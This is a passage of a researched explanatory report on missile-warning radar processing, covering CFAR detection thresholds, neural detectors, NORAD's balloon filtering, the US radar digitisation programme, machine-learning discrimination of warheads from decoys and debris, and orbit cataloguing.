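The formula follows from the exponential distribution. If the average is *m*, the chance of a false alarm is exp(−αm/s). Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives a factor of 1/(1 + α/N) for each reference cell, so P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and solving for α gives the rule. The noise level *s* cancels out, so it does not affect the false-alarm probability.

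With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, P^(−1/N) is 2.371 and the factor is 21.9. It would be 13.8 if the noise level were known, and is higher because the radar estimates the noise from only 16 readings. If an echo averages 20 times the noise and fluctuates randomly from one look to the next, as a tumbling object's does, the radar would detect it on 36% of looks, compared with 52% if the noise level were known. With 64 cells the factor falls to 15.4, but the noise is less likely to be uniform across so many.

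The rule is less reliable when the noise is uneven. Suppose a patch of aurora raises the noise tenfold and the cell under test lies just inside its edge, with eight reference cells in the patch and eight in quiet sky. The average is then too low, and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about one in 2,800. The threshold can also be too high. If the echo of a second missile, 100 times as strong as the noise, falls in one of the 16 reference cells, it raises the average about sevenfold and the threshold from 22 to roughly 159 times the noise. Two such missiles flying close together could hide each other.

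*Unfolding Target Detection with State Space Model* (Yu and Wu, 2024) reviews several CFAR variants that engineers have devised for these cases. Ordered-statistics CFAR sorts the reference cells by power and uses the one at a chosen rank to estimate the noise, so a single strong neighbour has little effect on the estimate. Greatest-of CFAR uses the higher of the noise estimates from the two sides, which prevents false alarms at an edge but hides more targets. Smallest-of CFAR uses the lower estimate, which hides fewer targets but allows more false alarms at an edge. All of these variants need careful tuning by someone who knows what conditions the radar will face.

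### Several looks

If a radar tested a million cells a second with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, noise would cross the detection threshold about once a second, or 86,400 times a day. The processor therefore checks each crossing before it starts a track. Warning radars steer their beams electronically, so they can make this check almost immediately by sending more pulses towards the same point.

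Noise rarely crosses the threshold repeatedly in the same place. Suppose that after each crossing the radar looks four more times, and starts a track only if, on at least two of those looks, a signal crosses the threshold within the ten cells where a real object could have moved. Noise has about one chance in 100,000 of crossing the threshold in those cells on any one look. It would pass the whole test about six times in ten billion, so a false track would start about once in 53 years. A real object that crosses the threshold on 80% of looks would pass 97% of the time.

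The designer can use some of this margin to increase sensitivity. If the radar accepts ten times as many crossings on every look, it detects somewhat weaker echoes, but noise then starts a false track about every 19 days. The track itself provides another check. Six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, determine the path of an object coasting under gravity, so every look after the first few can be checked against that path.

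### Echoes that repeat

These figures assume that the noise on each look is independent of the noise on the last. But much of the interference in long-range radars comes from real things in the sky, which are still there when the radar looks again.

Aurora forms about 100 km up, where charged particles from space strike the air and ionise it in sheets along the Earth's magnetic field. These sheets scatter radio waves strongly back to a radar that views them at right angles to the field, and the northern warning radars look across regions where aurora is common. A processor can often recognise auroral echoes because they spread over many distances and speeds, while a missile occupies only a few cells. The echoes still raise the noise and create the edges that cause errors in a CFAR rule.

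Meteors leave ionised trails at similar heights, and most of the trails fade within a second or so. The ionised air around the meteor itself also returns an echo, but it moves at 11 to 72 km a second, while an intercontinental warhead moves at about 7. The software removes most of these echoes by rejecting anything above a set speed.

The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, distorts radar echoes. Its free electrons delay the signal, so an object appears farther away by 40.3 · *E*/*f*² metres, where *f* is the frequency in hertz and *E* is the number of electrons in a column one metre square along the beam. At 435 MHz, with a fairly typical daytime *E* of 5 × 10¹⁷, the error is a little over 100 m, and it can be several times larger for a beam near the horizon. Operators can correct for a smooth ionosphere, but irregular patches are harder to deal with because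 they make an echo fade and recover from one look to the next.

Satellites and debris also return an echo on every look, and neither a higher threshold nor more looks would remove them. The processor uses the catalogue of known orbits to screen them out.

### Replacing the threshold with a network

A neural detector replaces the CFAR rule with a function that engineers fit to examples. They give a neural network thousands of radar returns with the target cells marked, and adjust its weights until its output is near 1 for those cells and near 0 for the rest. In use, the processor compares each output with a fixed threshold, often 0.5. A network can use the pattern of the surrounding cells, such as the slope at the edge of an aurora, whereas a CFAR rule reduces them to one average.

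But unlike CFAR, an ordinary classifier does not hold its false-alarm rate constant. In *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022) simulated a range of detection problems. The trained networks were usually as accurate as the classical tests, but in most of the experiments their false-alarm rate changed markedly when the noise level changed.

This happens because engineers train the network to make as few errors as possible over all the examples together, which does not require the errors to be spread evenly across noise levels. In quiet conditions a real target usually stands far above the noise, so a middling reading probably came from noise. In loud conditions real targets give middling readings too, so a classifier that minimises total errors reports more of those readings as targets and raises more false alarms.

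Suppose the radar takes *N* samples, and a target would add the same unknown amount to each. The classical test divides the square of the samples' sum by the sum of their squares. If the noise and everything else become ten times stronger, both parts grow by the same factor and the score stays the same. *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with many samples, an ideal classifier computes the classical score plus the logarithm of the noise power and a constant. Quadrupling the noise power therefore adds ln 4, about 1.4, to every score. A threshold that lets through one noise reading in 1,000 at the lower level lets through about one in 470 at the higher one. An operator who set the threshold at the lower level would therefore get about twice the expected false alarms at the higher one, even with the classifier working as trained.

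CFARnet corrects this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

classification error + λ · Σ d(scores under noise z, scores under noise z′).

For each noise setting, the engineers simulate a batch of readings with no target and run them through the network. They measure the distance *d* between the scores from each pair of settings and add these up. Training pushes the scores from different settings towards the same distribution. If the distributions match, any threshold gives the same false-alarm rate in every setting. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to bring the distributions closer together.

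The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a function *k* that is near 1 for two similar scores and near 0 for two very different ones. It is the average of *k* over pairs within one batch, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average over pairs across the two. The terms cancel if the batches follow the same distribution. The penalty uses only batches with no target, because the false-alarm rate depends only on those batches.

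Diskin and colleagues proved that, with many samples, a weak signal and some technical conditions, the classical test is the best detector that keeps its false-alarm rate constant. Under those conditions a network can at most match the test while using less computation. In simulated noise with occasional large spikes, the exact classical test took 25 milliseconds to process 10,000 readings, while the network took 0.8 milliseconds and was nearly as accurate. When neighbouring noise samples were correlated, a network trained without the penalty did better than the penalised network at any single noise setting. The penalised network did better when false alarms could not exceed 1% at any setting, which is closer to what a warning crew needs.

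All the data were simulated. The method requires this because engineers must be able to set the noise to any level, which they cannot do with a real aurora. The false-alarm rates are also far from those of a warning radar. Diskin and colleagues write that holding very low rates constant is still difficult and needs large batches. At one false alarm in a million, a batch of a million noise readings contains on average only one false alarm from which to estimate the rate, and proving that a network meets that rate takes far more readings.

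### What detectors since 2024 add

Yu and Wu, at the University of Hong Kong, built a network that keeps the structure of the CFAR rule, comparing each cell with an estimate from its neighbours, but learns the weights and the width of the window in training. It has about 260,000 parameters, a third as many as the convolutional network they compared it with. It detected 92.6% of target cells, with false alarms in 0.06% of empty ones. Four CFAR variants detected between 6% and 13% when tuned to match the network's false-alarm rate, and gave false alarms in 1.1% to 1.5% of cells when tuned to match its detection rate. On data not used in training, the network still detected 91.9% of target cells.

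The measurements are real, but they are of people in an office, a corridor and an activity room, within 6 m of a small commercial radar. A person at that distance fills many neighbouring cells, so an ordinary CFAR rule's reference cells contain parts of the target, which raises the threshold. This probably accounts for much of the tenfold advantage. A missile 3,000 km away does not fill neighbouring cells. A false-alarm rate of 0.06% is also 600 times one in a million.

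An aircraft has less room for computers than a large ground radar used for missile warning, so limiting computation matters more in an aircraft. Lallouet, Enderli and colleagues (2025), in *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used a search program to find smaller networks for aircraft radar. They trained and validated the networks on 80,000 simulated maps of distance and speed, each with ground clutter and up to six targets. Their best network had 48,209 parameters, compared with 120,441 for the one they started from. Its false-alarm rate was almost the same, at about 3 in 100,000 cells, or one false cell in every two maps of 128 by 128 cells. They compared it only with other networks, so the result does not show whether it beats a well-tuned CFAR rule.

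Bauw went further and replaced both the matched filter and the CFAR threshold. His network takes in the whole received signal, over 1,000 distance cells, and outputs a score for each cell. He simulated a hard case with up to 119 targets in one signal, some with distorted echoes. The classical chain used 20 reference cells and was set for a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

| Simulated echoes | Network: detected | Network: false alarms per million cells | Matched filter and CFAR: detected | Matched filter and CFAR: false alarms per million cells |
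|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.6% | 10 | 14.7% | 1,100 |
| Strong | 27.8% | 70 | 17.1% | 1,400 |
| Weak | 7.5% | 5 | 12.2% | 1,300 |
| Undistorted | 28.5% | 9 | 25.7% | 1,000 |
| Distorted | 6.7% | 60 | 3.6% | 1,600 |

Overall, the network detected more targets than the classical CFAR chain, with about a hundredth as many false alarms. It detected fewer of the weak echoes, which matter most to a warning radar because it has to find small objects at the limit of its range. The comparison may be a little unfair to the network, because Bauw left its threshold at 0.5 instead of lowering it to allow as many false alarms as the CFAR chain. The network's false-alarm rate also varied 14-fold between the groups of echoes, compared with 1.6-fold for the CFAR chain. It stayed well below the false-alarm limit in every group, but an operator could not have predicted the rate from one group to the next.

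The result also depended on the training data. When Bauw first trained the network on signals with a single type of chirp, it detected 12.6% of all targets, fewer than the classical chain. It outperformed the chain only after he added distorted echoes, signals with no targets and pulses of the wrong kind to the training set. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is used on. The matched filter needs no training data, because its designers know the pulse the radar transmits.

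None of these researchers used data from a missile-warning radar. The public evidence that a neural detector would outperform current processing on such a radar consists of simulations of other radars and one set of indoor measurements. Armed forces hold recordings from warning radars and may have run similar tests in secret.

### The echoes that NORAD discarded

A radar can also detect an object's echo but fail to report the object because a later filter removes the echo. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, described such a case in February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina that had crossed North America. He acknowledged that NORAD had failed to detect earlier balloons and called this a gap in its awareness.

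These radars search for aircraft and are separate from the ones that warn of ballistic missiles. They also pick up birds, weather and ground traffic, nearly all of it slow, so the processor discards anything below a set speed. Crews can filter by altitude as well. The speed filter removes balloons because they drift with the wind.

After the balloon, NORAD widened the limits on speed and began to examine smaller and slower objects. Within days, US fighters shot down three more, off northern Alaska, over the Yukon and over Lake Huron. Officials said the closer scrutiny might partly explain why the objects had suddenly appeared. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Without a better radar, NORAD had made the same trade-off as a crew that lowers a threshold, and it detected more harmless objects along with the ones it wanted.

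Machine learning can examine discarded data without passing all of it to a crew. US Northern Command, which VanHerck also led, had tried this before the balloon in a prototype named Pathfinder, working with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The software combined data from several older radars and other sensors, including returns that the existing systems did not use, and searched them for aircraft and drones. A faint return that one radar would reject can become convincing if a second radar detects one in the same place.

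VanHerck praised the project to Congress in 2021, but the command has not published how many objects Pathfinder found or how many false reports it produced. In 2023 he credited the improvement to the change of filters and did not mention a learned detector. Pathfinder shows that the US military has tried machine learning on real air-defence data, but not how well it worked.

Missile-warning radars look for much faster objects, so a minimum speed that filters out balloons doesn't hinder them. But their own filters are built around ballistic arcs and known orbits, so they are more likely to discard or lose track of an object that follows neither, such as a hypersonic glider.

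### Digitising the American radars

A learned detector needs digital samples of the received signal and modern computers to process them. The American warning radars are old, and Hitchens (2026), in *Space Force to overhaul legacy ground-based missile defense radar systems*, described their antennas and processors as mostly analogue. The Air Force did install new processing equipment in its upgraded radars, and tested it at Beale in California in May 2019. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed*, the programme manager said the main reason was obsolescence, since nobody made parts for equipment past a certain age.

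A larger replacement, Ground Based Radar Digitization, is now under way. The Department of the Air Force's *Ground Based Radar Digitization (GBRD)* (2025), a request for information from industry, covered the five upgraded warning radars and the one in North Dakota. The plan was to keep the high-power parts of the antennas and replace the electronics behind them, with the first site ready in 2028 and all six in 2030.

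By early 2026 the Space Force had expanded the plan to include Cobra Dane in Alaska and a space-surveillance radar at Eglin in Florida, and had decided to modernise the antennas as well. All eight radars would run the same software. A spokesperson told Hitchens that the first plan was like giving eight people eight different new computers. The Space Force now aimed to finish four sites by the end of 2029 and all eight by early 2031.

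The U.S. Space Force's request for proposals, *Ground Based Radar Digitization (GBRD)* (2026), names the same eight radars and describes a joint effort with the Missile Defense Agency. It puts better space domain awareness first among the aims, ahead of missile warning and missile defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* reported in May that the Space Force wanted $128 million for the 2027 fiscal year and expected to ask for $654 million from 2028 to 2031. The Space Force plans a preliminary design review in 2027.

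In July the Department of War announced agreements with three companies after receiving eight offers. Raytheon received $309.5 million, SciTec $93.7 million and WildStar $20.2 million, a total of $423.4 million for work that should end in April 2028. The companies will compete on their own designs while developing a common architecture that the government will own. The current scope is eight radars, the number given in Defense Daily's *Raytheon Receives Space Force Radar Contract For Missile Defense*, which reported Raytheon's own announcement. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force Selects Raytheon, SciTec & WildStar* gave six, a figure from the 2025 notice. The awards are hard to reconcile with the budget figures. They total more than half of the planned spending to 2031, and $107.4 million came from the 2025 budget, before that plan begins.

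No public document from the programme mentions machine learning. The 2025 request was for more tracking capacity, longer range, and better object classification and interference rejection, without naming a method. A February 2026 revision, summarised in Intelligence Community News' *Space Force issues GBRD RFI*, listed "lack of automation" among the faults of the present radars. It also promised "data-driven insight capabilities", a phrase the Space Force repeated in its request for proposals. The phrase could cover a neural detector or ordinary statistics on when parts wear out.

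The companies' announcements add little. Raytheon promised better performance and easier upgrades. Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly’s SciTec Awarded $94 Million U.S. Space Force Contract* (2026) mentions "AI-enabled defense software" only in a standing description of SciTec, which Firefly owns, not in its account of the award. The Space Force gives technical documents only to companies registered to receive export-controlled data, so the detailed requirements may contain more than the public notices.

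Even if the first version has no learned detector, the design makes it easier to add one. Digital receivers can record the raw signals that engineers would need to train it, and with common software the Space Force could install it at all eight sites in one update. An error in the detector would then affect all eight sites, so crews could no longer treat agreement between two radars as independent confirmation and would depend more on the infrared satellites to expose the mistake.

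## Telling warheads from decoys and debris

A warning radar usually has more than one object to track by the time it detects a missile. A launch puts what Breaking Defense (2017) called "a flying junkpile" into space, including burnt-out rocket motors and loose bolts. An attacker may add decoys, objects meant to pass for warheads. A radar that guides interceptors has to find the warhead among the decoys and debris, while a warning crew needs to know whether an attack is under way and how large it is.

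Above the atmosphere, velocity does not distinguish a warhead from decoys and fragments of the launcher, even though the warhead is much heavier. Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, and there is no air to slow the light ones, as Ingwersen and Lemnios (2000) explain in *Radars for Ballistic Missile Defense Research*. Drag separates the objects during re-entry, but little time remains by then, so a defender who wants to protect a wide area has to tell them apart earlier.

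A missile can carry only limited weight, so its decoys have to be light. According to Camp, Mayhan and O'Donnell (2000), in *Wideband Radar for Ballistic Missile Defense and Range-Doppler Imaging of Satellites*, this limit makes decoys differ from the warhead in size, shape or motion. In the 1960s their employer, Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre run by MIT, began building radars to measure such differences.

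### Size, shape and motion

The simplest measurement is the radar cross-section, or how large an object appears to a radar. It is the area of an imaginary reflector that would catch the radar's power, scatter it evenly in all directions and return an echo as strong as the object's. It depends on the wavelength and viewing angle as well as physical size, so it rises and falls as the object turns. Even a radar with poor resolution can record this variation.

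A range profile shows the strength of the echo at each distance along the line of sight. If the radar can resolve details smaller than the object, the profile of a warhead has separate peaks for its nose, the joints in its body and its base. The distance between the first and last peaks gives the warhead's length along the line of sight.

Micro-Doppler is the set of small frequency changes that spin and wobble add to the Doppler shift of the whole object. A warhead spins to keep its nose pointing the right way, and its axis slowly circles that direction like the axis of a top, a motion called precession. Debris usually tumbles. A point on the object that moves in a circle shifts the frequency of its echo by at most

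f = (2/λ) · ω · r · cos β,

where λ is the wavelength, ω the rate of rotation in radians per second, r the radius of the circle and β the angle between the line of sight and the plane of the circle.

Suppose a warhead's nose is 1.2 m from its centre of mass, and its axis tilts by 8 degrees and circles twice a second. The nose moves around a circle of 17 cm radius at 2.1 m a second. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the frequency of its echo varies by up to 140 Hz either side of the main Doppler shift, which is about 467,000 Hz for a missile approaching at 7 km a second. The echo from the edge of a 2 m panel tumbling at the same rate varies by up to 840 Hz. A radar looking almost along the axis of the wobble, with β at 85 degrees, would measure a variation of only 12 Hz for the warhead. A longer wavelength also reduces the variation, to 6 Hz even from the best angle at the 69 cm used by the upgraded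 US warning radars.

### Bandwidth and the radar in Alaska

A radar's range resolution, the smallest difference in distance at which it can separate two objects, is at best *c*/2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth, or frequency sweep, of the pulse. A large electronically steered radar can usually achieve a bandwidth of about a tenth of its operating frequency, so low-frequency radars have coarse resolution. Real radars have somewhat coarser resolution than the formula gives. ALCOR, which Lincoln Laboratory put into service on a Pacific atoll in 1970, has a bandwidth of 512 MHz and a resolution of 0.5 m rather than the theoretical 0.29 m, because its engineers shaped the signal to suppress false peaks beside each echo.

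*The LRDR* (2019), a post on the specialist blog Mostly Missile Defense, compares the American radars. Its figures for the Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) in Alaska are the blog's own rough estimates.

| Radar | Operating frequency | Bandwidth | Range resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five upgraded warning radars | 0.44 GHz | 30 MHz or less | 5 m or more |
| Cobra Dane, Alaska | 1.2 GHz | not given | 1.1 m, over a narrow range of angles |
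| LRDR, Alaska | 2 to 4 GHz (S-band) | about a third of X-band's | about three times coarser than X-band's |
| Sea-based X-band radar | 8 to 12 GHz (X-band) | 1 GHz | 0.25 m |

The Mostly Missile Defense blog post *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) gave the warning radars a bandwidth of 10 MHz and a resolution of 15 m. At that resolution, an object 2 m long fits inside a single cell, so the radar cannot measure its length. An X-band radar divides the same object into about eight cells.

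In 2004 GAO told Congress that neither Cobra Dane nor the upgraded radar in California could rigorously distinguish warheads from other objects. Their software could only sort objects into two classes, and it would label debris non-threatening but label both decoys and the vehicle that releases the warheads threatening. *Upgraded Early Warning Radar (UEWR)*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the upgraded radars similarly and adds that this first sorting leaves fewer objects for a higher-resolution radar to examine.

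The LRDR is meant to be one of those sharper radars. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which did much of the early design work, wrote in 2018 that an X-band version would have been better at discrimination, but not by enough to justify the cost. Mostly Missile Defense shows why the cost rises. The sensitivity of such a radar depends on its power, multiplied by its antenna area, multiplied by its gain. Power is proportional to the number of transmitting modules *N*. If the radar must steer its beam over a wide angle, area is proportional to *N*λ². Gain is proportional to area divided by λ². Together these make sensitivity proportional to *N*³λ², so an X-band radar as sensitive as an S-band one needs

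(λ_S / λ_X)^(2/3)

times as many modules. For wavelengths of 8.57 and 3.16 cm, that is 1.94 times as many. The estimate assumes that modules of both kinds are equally powerful, and X-band modules are probably weaker. The Sea-based X-band radar avoided the expense by spacing its modules widely, but it can steer its beam only about 12 degrees to either side.

Lockheed Martin first fielded the LRDR at Clear in late 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long Range Discrimination Radar* reports that a problem with the target cancelled a flight test in 2024, and that in June 2025 the radar detected, tracked and discriminated a live missile target "in a complex environment". The article does not say how many objects the radar had to sort or how alike they were. On 4 December 2025 the Space Force accepted the radar for missile warning, tracking and targeting. U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command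 Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance* says that its space-surveillance role had yet to undergo a trial. The announcement refers to the radar's "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms" but does not mention machine learning.

### From echo to class

Researchers who use neural networks for this task usually convert the echoes into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The processor first subtracts the Doppler shift of the object's overall motion. It then cuts the signal into short, overlapping stretches and calculates the strength of each frequency in each stretch. A wobbling nose appears in the spectrogram as a smooth wave, and a tumbling plate appears as broader, stronger sweeps.

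A convolutional network passes small filters over this image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as a rising edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives a score for each class, such as cone or plate. Engineers train the network on labelled examples. Many start with one already trained on a very large set of ordinary images and retrain it on radar images.

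Taking a second Fourier transform along the spectrogram's time axis produces a cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each speed recurs but not when it occurs. If an object wobbles three times a second, the diagram has a peak at 3 Hz.

### What the published tests measured

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images*, trained networks to recognise six simulated shapes: a cone, a rounded cone, a cone with fins, a cylinder, a curved plate and a square plate. They simulated an X-band radar sending 5,000 pulses a second and added noise ranging from ten times stronger than the echo to a hundred times weaker (signal-to-noise ratios of −10 to 20 decibels). For each type of image and each observation time, they had 93,312 images, split into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

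A standard network, ResNet-18, classified 97.25% of the spectrograms correctly after one second of observation and 98.40% after four. Its accuracy on cadence-velocity diagrams was 89.65% after one second and 91.79% after four. Using both images together raised the highest accuracy to 98.79%.

Jung and colleagues assigned images to training or testing at random, which makes these results look better than they are. Their counts correspond to 1,080 combinations of rotation rate, viewing angle and tilt for each kind of cone, with eight images of each combination, one clean and seven with different amounts of noise. For any test image, the chance that none of the other seven images of the same combination went into the training set is about one in 80,000. The test therefore measured whether the network could recognise a motion it had already seen, under different noise. It gives little idea of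 how well the network would handle a new shape or a new kind of motion.

Some of the same researchers used the same shapes and random split in *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Tracking an object gives the radar's viewing angle, so they stretched each image to undo the shrinkage by cos β in the formula above. Accuracy rose from 88.97% to 92.11% on cadence-velocity diagrams but fell by about three percentage points on spectrograms.

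In many of its errors, the network confused the two kinds of plate, which hardly matters to a defender. Lee and colleagues found that it separated wobbling cones from tumbling debris with more than 99.82% accuracy. But the simulated cones tilted by 4 to 12 degrees, while the debris turned end over end. The test left out the hardest case, a decoy that moves like a warhead.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, simulated five radars observing one missile flight for 280 seconds, with two objects in each of four classes: warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris. They set the signal-to-noise ratio at 12 decibels, an echo about 16 times as strong as the noise. They fed measured features, such as length or the variation in cross-section, to nine kinds of classifier simpler than a neural network.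 The average accuracy with one of their two ways of condensing the features was as follows.

| Simulated radar | Measurements per second | Length of each sample | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GHz, narrow bandwidth | 1 | 10 s | 67.7% |
| 1.5 GHz, narrow bandwidth | 500 | 2 s | 88.2% |
| 10.5 GHz, 1 GHz bandwidth | 1 | 10 s | 75.9% |
| 10.5 GHz, 1 GHz bandwidth | 10 | 4 s | 81.0% |
| 10.5 GHz, 1 GHz bandwidth | 500 | 2 s | 84.5% |
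| All five, combined by Bayes' rule | | | 96.7% |

The best single radar in the simulation had a narrow bandwidth but took 500 measurements a second. This suggests that frequent measurements can make up for coarse resolution, which would be encouraging for older radars. However, the radars also observed the objects from different angles, which may explain some of the difference in performance. None of them operated at a frequency as low as 0.44 GHz.

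The classifiers recognised debris easily, and most of their errors came from confusing warheads and decoys. For the slowest radar, the F1 score ranged from 15% to 58% for warheads, depending on the classifier, and from 79% to 95% for debris. The F1 score for warheads combines the share of warheads found with the share of warhead reports that were right.

Wei and colleagues also split their data at random. They cut the flight into overlapping samples starting one second apart and held back one in five for testing. About 96% of the test samples would have overlapped with an adjacent sample in the training set. One classifier reached 100% when they combined the five radars. That score is hard to trust on a task that the US National Academy of Sciences called the most formidable challenge for this kind of missile defence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation was limited and call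 for tests on several trajectories.

These results show that the choice of input matters, since the same network did about seven points better on spectrograms than on cadence-velocity diagrams. In *Ballistic target recognition based on multiple data representations and deep-learning algorithms*, Han, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of presenting range-Doppler images, which plot echoes by distance on one axis and speed on the other. They presented the data as images, as a sequence, and as the trajectories that echoes follow over time, with a network designed for each. They too used calculated echoes, from a cone-shaped target.

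The literature is large, and much of it is Chinese. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 150 works, including studies of cross-section, range profiles, micro-Doppler and two-dimensional images. Han and several of his colleagues worked at China's Air Force Engineering University, and the papers by Jung and by Lee had co-authors from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development and the radar manufacturer Hanwha Systems. These affiliations show military interest, but not that any armed force has fielded such a classifier.

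Researchers rely on simulation because, as Jung and colleagues write, it is difficult in practice to collect echoes from real warheads and debris in all their different motions. *On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets* (Persico, Clemente and colleagues, 2017) is one exception, as it tested its method on both simulated and real data. It compared hand-designed summaries of the cadence-velocity diagram instead of training a deep network. The team was mainly from universities, so its real data probably came from models, not warheads in flight.

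Governments have recordings of real flights. Lincoln Laboratory's radars have observed missile tests in the Pacific since the 1960s, and the June 2025 test of the LRDR would have added more. A classifier trained on such data could be much better than the published ones, or it could reveal problems that do not appear in the simulations. Outsiders cannot tell which.

### Small changes to the input

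The best public evidence on how fragile these networks are comes from radar recordings of people rather than missiles. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on 1,752 recordings of people doing six things, such as walking, sitting down, drinking or falling. The networks classified 86% and 89% of ordinary test recordings correctly.

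They then shifted the start of each recording by up to 20 steps of 4 to 8 milliseconds and scored the networks on the worst of these shifts. Accuracy fell to 76% and 77%. Such a shift does not change what the person did, and a radar in the field cannot start its recording at the same point in every movement.

Shifting the frequencies was worse. Once the recording had moved far enough from zero speed, both networks classified someone picking up an object as walking, with high confidence. They apparently relied more on the high average speed of walkers than on the pattern of limb movement. A network trained on missile echoes could make a similar mistake if the processor did not subtract the object's overall motion exactly. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an error of 1 m/s shifts the whole pattern by 67 Hz, almost half the frequency swing of the warhead's nose in the earlier example.

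Czerkawski and colleagues also made adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. Their program calculated which small change to each value would most increase the network's error, applied it, and repeated this up to 20 times within a fixed limit. Both networks misclassified every altered recording. Examples designed against one network also cut the other's accuracy by more than half, to 39% and 41%, so an attacker might not need a copy of the target network.

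These changes were made directly to the processed data. In a real attack, an opponent would have to produce them in the echoes of objects thousands of kilometres away, without knowing the exact viewing angle, which is far harder. Czerkawski and colleagues accept that such examples are less likely in practice and use them mainly to measure how robust a network is.

Training on adversarial examples raised one network's accuracy on such examples from zero to 40% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89% to 84%. Changing the input to cadence-velocity diagrams worked better. The networks kept an ordinary accuracy of 85% to 88%, and the time shifts barely affected them, because the diagram does not record when a movement happened. Adding adversarial training brought accuracy on adversarial examples to about 80%. In the simulated missile studies, however, the same diagrams gave lower accuracy than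 spectrograms, so an engineer who chose the input by test score alone would choose spectrograms, which may be more fragile.

### What a warning crew needs to know

In missile defence, if the classifier mislabels a warhead as debris, the warhead may get through, and if it mislabels debris as a warhead, the defender wastes an interceptor. Better discrimination may also threaten the other side's deterrent and so encourage it to build more missiles, but how far it does so is a separate question about strategy.

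Warning crews work with less detailed information. Their radars estimate where an attack was launched and where it will land, according to the Missile Defense Agency fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars, AN/FPS-132*. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars* reports that even the upgraded radars would accurately track only a few warheads with simple decoys. A crew can often do its job without knowing which of several objects is the warhead, because all of them came from the same missile and are heading for the same region.

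A decoy is also evidence of an attack, or at least of a military missile, since a satellite launcher has no reason to carry one. Counting decoys as threatening, as in the sorting GAO described, therefore suits warning better than missile defence. A program that removed suspected decoys from the warning display would discard useful evidence, and if it mistook warheads for decoys, it would make a real attack look smaller.

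Mistaking debris for warheads makes an attack look larger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each missile releases one warhead and 20 pieces of debris, and that a classifier labels 3% of the debris as warheads. A single missile would then have a 46% chance of appearing to carry more than one warhead. An attack by 200 missiles would produce about 120 false warheads in addition to the 200 real ones. Infrared satellites provide a check, because they count missiles while the engines burn and don't detect the debris. An overcount would do the most harm when only a few missiles are in flight, because a leader may respond differently to several warheads than to one.

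If a radar looked at each of the 4,200 objects in this example for two seconds, one at a time, it would need two hours and 20 minutes, several times longer than the flight. A radar can switch between objects from pulse to pulse, but it still has to dismiss most of them using quicker measurements. Machine learning could help with this even if it can't reliably tell warheads from decoys. The simulations suggest that separating tumbling debris from a steadily spinning object is easier, and doing so would remove the most clutter from a warning crew's screen.

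The LRDR sends tracks and discrimination data to the interceptors' fire-control system, and the Space Force has also accepted it for missile warning. Warning crews will therefore have finer judgements about individual objects than older radars could offer. If software makes those judgements, its designers have probably tuned it to avoid missing warheads, because wasting an interceptor is better than losing a city. That tuning would make it mistake more decoys and debris for warheads, which missile-defence crews can tolerate more easily than warning crews can.

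## Keeping track of objects in orbit

Warning radars can ignore known satellites by using a catalogue that lists the orbits of tens of thousands of objects. The orbits must be accurate enough to predict where each object will be when a radar next detects it.

### From short tracks to orbits

An object in low orbit crosses a radar's view in a few minutes at most, and a busy radar may follow it for only seconds. The radar sends this short track to the centre that keeps the catalogue of known objects. Software there predicts where each object should have been at that time and looks for a match. If it finds one, it updates its estimate of the object's orbit to fit both the new and older measurements. If several unmatched tracks fit a single orbit, the centre adds a new object to the catalogue. It then projects all the orbits forward to predict close approaches and tell the sensors where to look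 next.

The centre has to keep updating the orbits because small errors grow. If the estimate of an object's speed is wrong by Δv, the prediction drifts along the orbit by 3 · *T* · Δv on every revolution, where *T* is the orbital period. For a satellite 500 km up, which takes about 95 minutes to go round, an error of 1 m/s puts the prediction 17 km out after one revolution and about 260 km out after a day. Tracks from later passes reduce the error, because the time between passes gives the period far more precisely than a radar can measure speed. *Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar* (Hennessy, Yardley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Australian radar that obtains accurate orbits by combining coarse detections from several passes.

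### How many objects there are

The European Space Agency (ESA) counted 44,964 objects in orbit at the end of 2025, according to its *Space Environment Report* of May 2026. During that year, 8,488 objects were added to the count and 1,881 fell back into the atmosphere. More than half of the new objects were satellites, and another 3,509 could not be traced to a launch.

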